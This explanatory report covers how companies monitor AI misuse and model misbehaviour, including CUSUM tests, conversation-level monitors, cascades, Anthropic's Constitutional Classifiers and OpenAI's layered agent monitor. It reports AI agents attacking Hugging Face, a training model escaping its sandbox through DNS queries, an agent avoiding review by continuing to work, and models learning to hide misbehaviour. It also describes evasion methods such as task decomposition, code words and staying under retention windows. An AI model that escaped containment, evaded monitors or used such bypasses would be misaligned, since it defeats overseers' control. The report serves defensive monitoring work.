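Dividing a task also gets around a model's refusals. Brown and colleagues collected 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts, put these to GPT-5 and combined the replies, the two models got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but the weaker model on its own scored little better than chance.

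Llama Guard 3, which classified one prompt at a time, barely distinguished the parts of refused questions from the parts of permitted ones. Its AUC was 0.60 on these divided questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, so divided questions remained harder to detect.

### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that judges each message afresh throws away whatever it learned from the previous one. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 as a method of continuous inspection, keeps a running total instead:

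S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ℓ(t)), with an alarm when S(t) ≥ h

The total starts at zero. ℓ(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of message t, the natural logarithm of how many times more common such a message is in misuse than in ordinary use. A message equally common in both adds nothing, and one more common in ordinary use lowers the total.

If each of a fraudster's messages adds 0.4 to the total, each is about 1.5 times as common in misuse as in ordinary use. With the threshold h at 5, the total is 4.8 after 12 messages and passes the threshold at message 13, when it reaches 5.2. Together, those 13 messages are about 180 times as likely in misuse as in ordinary use. A monitor that scored each message separately would have to flag every message with a ratio of 1.5 to catch him, and would also flag a great deal of harmless traffic.

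If 1 account in 10,000 is used for fraud, even a ratio of 180 from the 13 messages raises the chance that this account is one of them to only about 1 in 56.

Because the total can't fall below zero, people can't build up credit through ordinary messages. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a signal-processing paper, explains that without this rule the total may be far below zero when the change comes, which delays detection. For example, 200 ordinary messages that each subtract 0.3 would bring an account's total to −60. A thief who then took over the account could send 162 incriminating messages before the alarm, compared with 12 if the total had stopped at zero.

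The same rule means the company doesn't need to know when the misuse began, because S(t) equals the largest total from any starting point up to the present, or zero if every such total is negative. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows this for a model's reasoning steps.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) restates a classical result by Lorden and Moustakides that the cumulative-sum test has the shortest worst-case detection delay of all rules with the same average time to a false alarm. This holds only if ℓ(t) is the true log-likelihood ratio, which no company knows for its users' messages. A company has to estimate the ratios from labelled examples or convert a monitor's scores into something similar.

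A simple total of the messages' scores also counts each score in full, even when the messages all look suspicious because of the same harmless topic. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for changes in each score given what came before it.

### Delay, false alarms and heavy users

Raising the threshold delays the alarm but makes false alarms much rarer. If the ratios are exact and the messages independent, a harmless user will send an average of at least eʰ messages before causing a false alarm. The next table compares this minimum with the delay in catching the fraudster whose messages each add 0.4.

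| Threshold h | Alarm for the fraudster | Average harmless messages before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Message 8 | At least 20 |
| 5 | Message 13 | At least 148 |
| 10 | Message 25 | At least 22,000 |
| 15 | Message 38 | At least 3.3 million |

The delay grows in proportion to h, while the minimum in the last column grows exponentially. That makes a high threshold attractive for a very large service. With a billion harmless messages a day, a threshold of 5 could allow nearly 7 million false alarms daily, whereas a threshold of 15 would allow about 300 at most. But the delay at a threshold of 15 is 38 messages, and a fraudster may need fewer than that.

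*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to jailbreaks that wear down a model's resistance over several turns. Before each reply, its monitor calculates a risk score from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, converts the score into log-odds and adds it to a running total. When the total is high but below the threshold, the monitor simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. It raises an early alarm if the attacks would increase the total much more than the harmless messages.

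On the main test collection, the monitor caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model complied, and wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 93.8% of attacks, 1.49 turns ahead, but wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. With the cumulative sum but without the simulation, the warning fell to 0.53 turns. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were an attack, about one in 890 of the complete monitor's flags would be correct, so the flags would need further checks before anyone acted on them.

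These conversations averaged only about five turns, and the method might do worse in long ones. Yan and colleagues subtract the average score for harmless conversations from each score, so a harmless user's total has no tendency to fall. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* warns that such a total can cross the threshold even when nothing has changed. If the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a harmless user's total would reach a threshold of 5 after roughly 40 messages on average. Subtracting slightly more than the average would prevent most of these false alarms but slow the detection of real attacks.

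A company also can't assume that its monitor's settings will still work after it changes models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on rules for detecting a decline in a model's reasoning over long conversations. A cumulative-sum rule developed on GPT-4o mini detected only 6 of 18 declines in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. This was not misuse detection, but a misuse monitor that adds up a model's scores or activations may need new settings for a new model for the same reason.

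Heavy users cause more false alarms because they send more messages, much as long conversations do for a monitor without a memory. Security researchers also cause them because the ratio compares misuse with the average user, who doesn't ask about malware every day. If a researcher's messages add 0.1 on average, her total reaches a threshold of 5 after about 50 messages. Raising the threshold to 15 delays the alarm until about message 150, but she will eventually reach any threshold if her average stays above zero.

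A company could compare her with other security professionals instead. If her questions are slightly more typical of that group than of criminals, her average falls below zero and her total stays low. Criminals would then have a reason to pose as security professionals, so the company would have to verify who qualifies. The company could also let old evidence fade, for example by keeping only 90% of the total at each message. The researcher's total would then level off at about 1, but the fraudster's would level off at 4, and he would never trigger the alarm.

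### Reading the whole conversation again

Adding up scores fails when no message is evidence on its own. If cover letters and interview answers are equally common among honest and dishonest applicants, each adds zero to the total, however many there are. A monitor can detect this kind of harm only by considering the messages together.

In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use a language model as a sequential monitor. It rereads the conversation each time a message arrives and judges whether the requests so far serve a harmful goal. According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitor performed well even with inexpensive models when Chen's team tested it on DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks split into harmless-looking requests, with the splits checked by humans. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests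 made the harmful goal harder to recognise.

The test counted any flag at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable as a success, even a flag on the first message. It scored the monitors only on the user's messages. Pramod and colleagues designed their October 2026 benchmark to test whether monitors react to what the agent does, and whether they do so at the right time.

DecomposedHarm supplied 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, each divided into separate requests. The harmful tasks have 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. A language model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls. A second version of the 582 harmful conversations has harmless requests mixed in. Another 1,644 conversations match a harmful one up to the point where the agent refuses to continue. The remaining 2,828 contain prompt injections, which the agent obeys in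 about two-thirds of cases and ignores in the rest.

Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 were sets of instructions for a general language model. The other three were Llama Guard 4 with two different policies and Qwen3Guard. Content-framed monitors judged whether the requests and other text in the conversation pointed to a harmful goal. Action-framed monitors judged what the agent was doing, sometimes with the whole conversation as context.

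The next table shows results for five configurations with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. "On time" is the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag fell within a labelled period (explained in the next part).

| What the monitor reads and judges | Divided tasks: recall | Divided tasks: on time | Injections: recall | Injections: on time |
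|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; its action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that a first model picks out; how suspicious they are | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| User and tool messages; the chance of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% | None within the limit | None within the limit |

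The monitor that read only the latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and reading the whole conversation raised this to 94%. This gain is smaller than one might expect from the definition of a divided task, because in many of the conversations at least one of the agent's actions must have looked suspicious by itself.

The two content-framed monitors in the table failed on injections because the harmless conversations also contained the malicious instruction and differed only in that the agent ignored it. A monitor that reacted to the instruction flagged both kinds, and the one that judged intent couldn't flag any harmful conversations without also flagging at least 63% of the harmless ones. A security team might still want to know that somebody planted the instruction, but that is a poor reason to stop an agent that is behaving correctly.

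The results partly support Chen, Joshi and colleagues' claim about inexpensive models. On divided tasks, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the action-framed version's AUC fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter model.

Rereading long conversations takes a lot of compute, even with a small model. In a conversation of 50 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation so far after each message processes 255,000. Saving intermediate results, as in self-assessment, avoids much of this work.

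Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite *Distributed attacks in Persistent-State AI control* (Hills, Caspary and Stickland, 2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task across several changes to a program. Only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the task, while those that were just given more of the history missed it. This suggests that a company should store a monitor's earlier judgements as well as the text.

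### When a flag comes at the right time

Pramod and colleagues define the harm window as the period in which a flag counts as timely. It opens with the agent's first message that commits to anything harmful. It closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal, or with the message that commits to this goal if no tool call follows.

In one 72-message example, the agent drafts an email at message 14 asking a company's employees for their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. After receiving passwords, the agent logs in. It decides at message 67 to send the stolen data to the attacker and does so at message 68. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that may be harmless, while a flag at message 71 would be too late to save the data.

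The window for flagging an injection is short, with a median of two messages, but the best monitors still flagged more than 90% of injections on time. On divided tasks, where the median window is ten messages, no configuration flagged more than 50% on time. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these and found that preparatory steps that did no direct harm had often triggered them. In one case, nothing in the conversation before the flag was harmful.

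The figures make some monitors look worse than they are. The monitor that judged the intent behind the tasks was on time in only 17% of cases, but its first flag often came one message early, on the user's request just before the window opened. Such a flag would still be useful to a company that wants to stop an agent before it acts. When Pramod and colleagues allowed flags up to four messages early, the share on time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined, and the monitors' ranking did not change.

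The start of the window is also uncertain. Language models labelled it, and when a different model relabelled 40 conversations, the two chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. In the email example, a reviewer could reasonably say that the harm began with the draft at message 14. However, the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same conversations they used for the results. With thresholds chosen on separate conversations, Gemma's on-time share for divided tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

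The conversations that end in a refusal give clearer evidence that monitors react to the subject as well as to what happens. In some of them, the agent refuses when it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step. With most models, action-framed monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The monitor that judged intent usually scored the refusal itself 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, even though the agent had just prevented the harm.

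An early flag matters most if software immediately stops the agent in response, because stopping it may end a legitimate task. These results don't measure how well the monitor works against someone who knows about it. A single model also wrote all the agent's replies, so results with real agents could differ.

### From one account to many

Starting a new conversation erases a user's history unless the company stores it by account. Brown and colleagues tested monitors that evaluate a user's past requests together. The simplest checked only the most recent requests, fewer than 100. It worked when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when an attacker mixed in so many harmless ones that the earlier harmful requests were no longer among those it checked.

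The improved monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and has a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on the judge's ability to connect the requests.

Mixing in harmless requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably. The method also disadvantages heavy users, because their suspicious-looking requests accumulate. If 1 in 20 of a security researcher's requests looks suspicious, the monitor will have 30 suspicious ones to show the judge after about 600 requests, even if the other 570 were completely innocent.

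Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a stolen access key look ordinary one at a time. They may still be unusual for that customer, as when an insurer's key is suddenly used to request network scans. Comparing an account with its own past activity doesn't work if it was used for fraud from the start, so the company must compare it with other users' accounts.

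Brown and colleagues assume that the company can trace all requests to one user. Somebody who opens 100 accounts breaks that assumption, and the company has to link the accounts. Shared payment cards, devices or network addresses can reveal a connection, although students in one residence may also share a network address. Software can also cluster similar requests by converting each text into a list of numbers and grouping texts whose lists are close together. If 300 new accounts each ask for one slightly different delivery notice with a payment link, the cluster stands out even though no account has much history.

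Similar wording alone is weak evidence of coordination, because unrelated people copy the same prompts from the internet, as with the jailbreak template that accounted for 191 flags in the study of chatbot mistreatment. Coordinated pairs of accounts are also rare among all possible pairs, whose number grows much faster than the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly linked just one unrelated pair in a billion would create about 500 false links. Each could cast suspicion on an innocent person by linking them to a criminal.

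Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, documents a coordinated campaign. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes how one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others in the operation mentioned earlier, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. Each helper's conversation would contain only its own part of the attack. Pramod and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent that delegates the tasks, because its conversation contains every request it sends. If the attacker runs that agent on another company's model, a company can't monitor it and would have to link the helpers instead, perhaps through stolen credentials that appear in more than one session.

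In an earlier case, in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it considered Chinese state-sponsored and that had targeted about 30 organisations (*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*). According to Fortune (2025), the investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. Accounts it hadn't yet found could presumably have continued in the meantime.

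These cases show that a company can uncover coordinated misuse, but not what share of it the company finds. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic described the cases in its 2026 report as notable rather than typical.

### Keeping history without giving up privacy

Connecting messages over time requires somebody to store information about them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms have preferred zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. A monitor can still check each request under such a contract, but it can't compare today's request with last week's.

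Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models in June 2026 and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. ARC Prize, an independent tester that keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

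A 30-day limit also lets patient attackers stay below the threshold. If the fraudster whose messages each add 0.4 sends one every three days, a 30-day record holds about ten of them at a time. Their total is about 4, so he never reaches a threshold of 5. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but did not show that the period had to be 30 days.

A company could delete the messages and keep only a single number for each account, its running total. That would protect privacy much better and could track accounts for longer than 30 days. But a reviewer couldn't check why the total was high, and the company couldn't recalculate it after improving the monitor. The company also couldn't use the total to detect divided tasks, because the evidence for those is in how the messages fit together.

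In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitor for business customers that is now in public beta. The 30-day requirement remains, but customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans.

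Each Safety Case that the system opens lists the kind of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. Abdullahi advises customers to assign a team that can review the transcripts and respond within seven calendar days. According to Metz, Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the conversations. Seven days may be enough to deal with a careless employee, but an agent breaking into a database could finish long before then. Customers therefore still need other monitors that act immediately.

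Accounts differ on what the customer's staff can read. Abdullahi writes that they review the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the safety records are stored in a protected format that staff can't read directly. If so, reviewers would need another copy of the conversations, such as the customer's own software logs, to judge whether an alert was correct.

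Separate storage may also make it harder to link accounts. Suppose a criminal steals keys from five companies and uses each key for a fifth of a task. Each company's records would contain only that fifth. Anthropic could compare the five alerts, if there were any, but its staff couldn't read the conversations behind them. The customer also reviews evidence against itself, which works well if an outsider stole its key but less well if its own managers are responsible.

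The beta also excludes some data, including separately uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, according to Abdullahi. The last exclusion matters most because divided tasks are likely to occur in long agent sessions. People with ordinary subscriptions can't choose the new arrangement, and Anthropic itself still retains their data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

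OpenAI still offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. With private inference, a history-based monitor could run only inside the protected system, and OpenAI's investigators would have to rely on the alerts it sent them.

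## Checking all traffic cheaply and suspicious traffic closely

Monitors that reread whole conversations, or compare an account with its past activity, need too much compute to run on every message in a large service. Companies can still use them in a cascade, where these monitors examine only what a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged. A cascade can save a great deal of compute, but every extra stage can also miss harm, and the slower stages have to keep up with live traffic.

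### What a cascade costs

Suppose an activation probe adds 0.1% to the cost of generating a response, and a language-model judge adds 20%. If the company judged every response, monitoring would add 20%. If the probe screens everything and passes 5% to the judge, the total is

0.1% + 5% × 20% = 1.1%

The judge accounts for 1.0 of those 1.1 percentage points, although it checks only 5% of responses. Halving that share to 2.5% would cut the total to 0.6%, while eliminating the probe's contribution would cut it only to 1.0%.

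The 5% has to be a share of the text, because the judge costs more to run when it reads more. Long conversations give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm, so it will send more of them to the judge. If the probe sends 5% of conversations and they are three times as long as average, they contain 15% of the text and the total rises to 3.1%.

The delay also affects users unevenly. If the company holds each suspicious response for the six seconds the judge takes to check it, one user in 20 waits six seconds, quite possibly for the answer to a harmless question about medicine. The other 19 don't wait at all, so the average wait is only 0.3 seconds.

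### How the errors combine

Suppose the probe passes on 95% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. The judge, used alone, would flag 90% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones. If the two make their errors independently, both rates multiply:

recall = 95% × 90% = 85.5%

false-positive rate = 5% × 0.2% = 0.01%

Among 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, this cascade would flag 855 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 46%. The judge alone would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 4%.

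Real monitors share weaknesses, so the gain is usually smaller. A crime novel's chapter about a poisoning, for example, may mislead both the probe and the judge for the same reason. In the worst case, the 5% of conversations that the probe passes on include every harmless one that the judge would wrongly flag. The cascade then still saves compute, but its false-positive rate is 0.2%, the same as the judge's alone.

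Shared weaknesses affect recall much less than they affect the false-positive rate. Depending on how their errors overlap, a cascade of these two monitors catches between 85% and 90% of harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate between zero and 0.2%. Recall reaches 90% if the probe misses only conversations that the judge would also have missed. A company that wants to know the cascade's precision should therefore test the judge on harmless conversations that the probe has sent to it, because a random sample of harmless traffic would contain few of them.

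The later stages of the cascade, including the judge, check only the conversations that the probe flags, so they can't catch an attack it misses. The probe's threshold should therefore be low. A false alarm takes the judge only six seconds to check.

### From the response to the alert

In the example of the man and his bank message, the probe runs on the same machines as the language model and scores each token as the model writes it. A check at this point can delay the response, so it must finish within milliseconds. The bank message scores high enough to need a closer look but too low to block, so the man receives it immediately.

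The chatbot's software then adds an event to a queue on disk. The event records the account, the conversation, and the probe's score and version. If the judge slows down or crashes, events wait in the queue and the chatbot keeps responding to users as usual.

When a copy of the judge becomes free, it takes the next event and fetches the conversation and any earlier flags on the account from a store of past records. By now the man may have asked how to send 5,000 texts from changing numbers, which makes the case much clearer. But if messages reach the store a minute late, the judge may miss the most incriminating part of the conversation. The judge saves its verdict in the store for later checks. It sends high scores to the alert service, which picks the right team and combines alerts about the same account.

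If a judge crashes before it confirms that it has finished, the queue normally hands the event to another copy of the judge, because losing an event would be worse than judging it twice. The alert service needs to recognise the repeated event number. Otherwise a reviewer could receive two alerts about one message and mistake them for two pieces of evidence.

### How many judges a service needs

Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, gives the average number of items in any steady system:

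number in the system = arrivals per second × average seconds each one stays

A service that handles 40,000 conversations a minute and flags 5% of them sends the judge 2,000 a minute, or 33.3 a second. If the judge takes six seconds to review each one, the service must run 200 copies of it at once (33.3 × 6).

Flags arrive in bursts, and 200 copies working all the time could never clear the backlog after one. With 250 copies, the company can judge 2,500 flags a minute, and each copy is busy 80% of the time on average.

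Even this may not be enough on a busy day. Suppose a poisoning is in the news, many people ask about it, and flags rise to 3,000 a minute. The backlog grows by 500 a minute and reaches 30,000 after an hour. A new flag then waits 12 minutes for a judge, which is long enough for an agent to delete many files. Once flags return to 2,000 a minute, the judges need another hour to catch up.

The company can soften the effect of an overload by judging the highest-scoring conversations first, using a smaller and faster judge, or temporarily raising the probe's threshold. All three are likely to miss or delay some harmful cases, so the company should keep a list of the conversations it skipped and judge them when traffic falls. An attacker might cause an overload on purpose by sending thousands of harmless requests that look alarming, so that the harmful one waits behind them. The company can make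 this harder by limiting how many places in the queue one account or group of linked accounts can take.

If the check that can hold responses stops working, the company must either let responses through unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or hold them all, which they call failing closed. A check that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. At 40,000 conversations a minute, failing open would leave about 1.7 million conversations unchecked in that time, including about 170 harmful ones if 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Failing closed would interrupt 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

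For a homework helper, it makes sense to let responses through when the check fails and judge the stored conversations later. For questions close to biological weapons, it is safer to hold the responses, especially since an attacker who knows that they go through when the check fails has a reason to make it fail. With an agent, the company can compromise by letting it keep reading files and holding only actions that nobody can undo.

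### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's published work on its classifiers shows how much a cascade can save in practice. The classifiers are meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced them and reports on thousands of hours of attempts to break them.

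The 2025 system, which was not yet a cascade, checked every request with one classifier and every response with another that did not see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system added 23% to the compute needed and refused 0.38% of live traffic, which limited its use.

Further attacks exposed a weakness in judging requests and responses separately. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a dangerous question through a long computer program and told the model to put them together. Others had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so the response looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the request.

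These tricks make the model less capable by varying amounts. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers.

The first redesign replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade but used about 50% more compute than the older design. The next version was a cascade, in which a smaller exchange classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The final version uses an activation probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second.

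To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a set of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer. A method that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The first row of the table combines the original system's refusal rate with test results for the researchers' rebuilt version.

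| System | Compute cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 1) | Refusal rate | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 1 | 0.38% of live traffic | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 0.1% of WildChat | 2 in 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.28 | At most 0.1% of WildChat | 5 in 569,000 queries | None |
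| Cascade with probes | Under 0.04 | 0.05% of live traffic | Lowest rate of the four | None |

The researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to set thresholds, so the 0.1% figures are targets and not comparable with the rates for live traffic. They measured the 0.05% figure in a shadow deployment, where the monitor scored real traffic without affecting responses.

If the rebuilt 2025 system had the same 23% overhead as the original, the four designs would have overheads of about 23%, 35%, 6% and 1%, respectively. These estimates are rough because overhead also depends on the size of the model that the classifiers protect.

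The two-stage version cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the cascade. Newer models and more efficient software had already made the larger classifier three times cheaper by itself, so adding the first stage reduced the cost by a further factor of about 1.8.

The first stage also used most of the remaining compute. It used about a third as much per exchange as the larger classifier, but it read every exchange, while the larger classifier read only a tenth of them. The first stage therefore used 0.33 of every 0.33 + 0.10 units of compute, or 77%. This is the opposite of the earlier example, where the judge used nearly all the compute, and it explains why a probe was such a good replacement. Removing 77% of the compute would leave about a quarter of it. The version with probes used only an eighth, so it must have used less in the second stage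 too.

The evidence that the newer designs are harder to break is weaker than it looks from the rates. At the 2025 design's rate, attackers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If the exchange classifier were no better than that design, there would be about a 20% chance that they would find two or fewer. The cascade's result is more convincing, since the same calculation gives a chance of about 5%. But both calculations treat queries as independent, when one person may send thousands while developing a single attack. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments before they tested the cascade.

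The time needed to find attacks follows a similar pattern. Universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak.

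In 10 million exchanges, the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. Most of those 5,000 would probably still be mistakes. Even if 1 in 100,000 exchanges were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, which seems high, at most 1 in 50 refusals would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes and separate classifiers detect partly different things, so combining them works better than using either alone. A cascade needs this difference between its monitors to reduce false alarms. The result is consistent with Karne's finding that seven monitors tended to miss the same softly worded requests, because two monitors can complement each other on one kind of attack and both miss another.

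Google DeepMind independently reached a similar design for Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, which reviews both papers, notes that Anthropic's probe reads all of the model's layers and covers both requests and responses, while DeepMind's reads one middle layer and covers only requests. Both systems look for misuse by people, and neither was designed for a model that learns during training to keep its activations from triggering the probe.

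### OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology

Since 2025, OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, have described a two-tier monitor for biological misuse. A fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model checks the response against a list of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it.

The classifier has a much easier task than Anthropic's first stage, because recognising biology is easier than recognising danger. It can send nearly every dangerous conversation to the reasoning model without having been trained to recognise attacks, unless the attacker disguises the subject. But it also sends every harmless biology question, such as a pupil's question about cell division. If 3% of all traffic were about biology, the reasoning model would have to check all of it.

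This design does little to protect biologists from false alarms. Nearly all their conversations reach the reasoning model, so the false-positive rate they experience is close to that model's rate. The average for all users is much lower because it includes the many people who never mention biology.

### OpenAI's four-layer system for agents

OpenAI uses a longer cascade to look for misbehaviour by its own models. It expanded the system after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and published the details on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the attack began during internal cybersecurity tests in which the monitors for such behaviour were off.

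The post numbers the layers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes with a low threshold, which catch as much misbehaviour as possible but raise many false alarms. OpenAI is still studying how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

In Layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps distinguish forbidden actions from ones the instructions allowed.

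Traffic from reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, goes straight to this reviewer without passing the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes". That could mean the probes would flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little, or that they might miss too much where a miss would be especially serious. OpenAI therefore gives up most of the saving from a cascade for this traffic. With the invented costs from the beginning of this section, monitoring it would add 20% instead of 1.1%.

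The reviewer checks these agents whenever they finish a turn or summarise their earlier work to save space. OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. A test of an earlier version by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, showed why these extra checks are needed. Diario TI reports that the earlier monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could avoid review for as long as it kept working. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July because the monitor skipped the summaries. Better judges can't fix such gaps, because the missing traffic never reaches them.

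If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what a test was for, work out the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. This takes far more compute than a single reading, but it can reveal that a suspicious command was part of a test that was supposed to involve breaking into a practice server.

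OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that need a quick response, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger. The two need different thresholds because researchers, unlike a security team, can wait a week for an interesting case.

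Layer 3 compares the conversation with outside evidence, such as network logs, other system records and information about earlier incidents. It covers sensitive work such as training, tests and internal use of Codex. The security investigator uses the results to decide whether to alert a person. For work Layer 3 doesn't cover, it can send the alert directly from Layer 2.

The log check is probably the most valuable addition, because its evidence doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. If an agent describes a download as routine, a judge that reads only the conversation may accept that, but a network log still shows the connection to an outside server. The log can also show that an agent that wrote about attacking a website never contacted it. But logs have gaps, and an agent with administrator access might be able to change them.

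The full cascade has caught at least one real case. In September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses. The monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it improved containment. OpenAI also reports that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack through the new system, the warning came earlier.

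Most of this monitoring is asynchronous, so training continues while the investigators work, and a dangerous action can finish before the cascade does. Some critical alerts therefore pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would also pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI leaves flagged examples in the training data and doesn't change their rewards, because lower rewards could teach the model to hide its misbehaviour, as in the experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues.

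Coverage depends on how capable the model is. The Tribune reports in *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* that the system covers every reinforcement learning run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 18 the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which they use tools.

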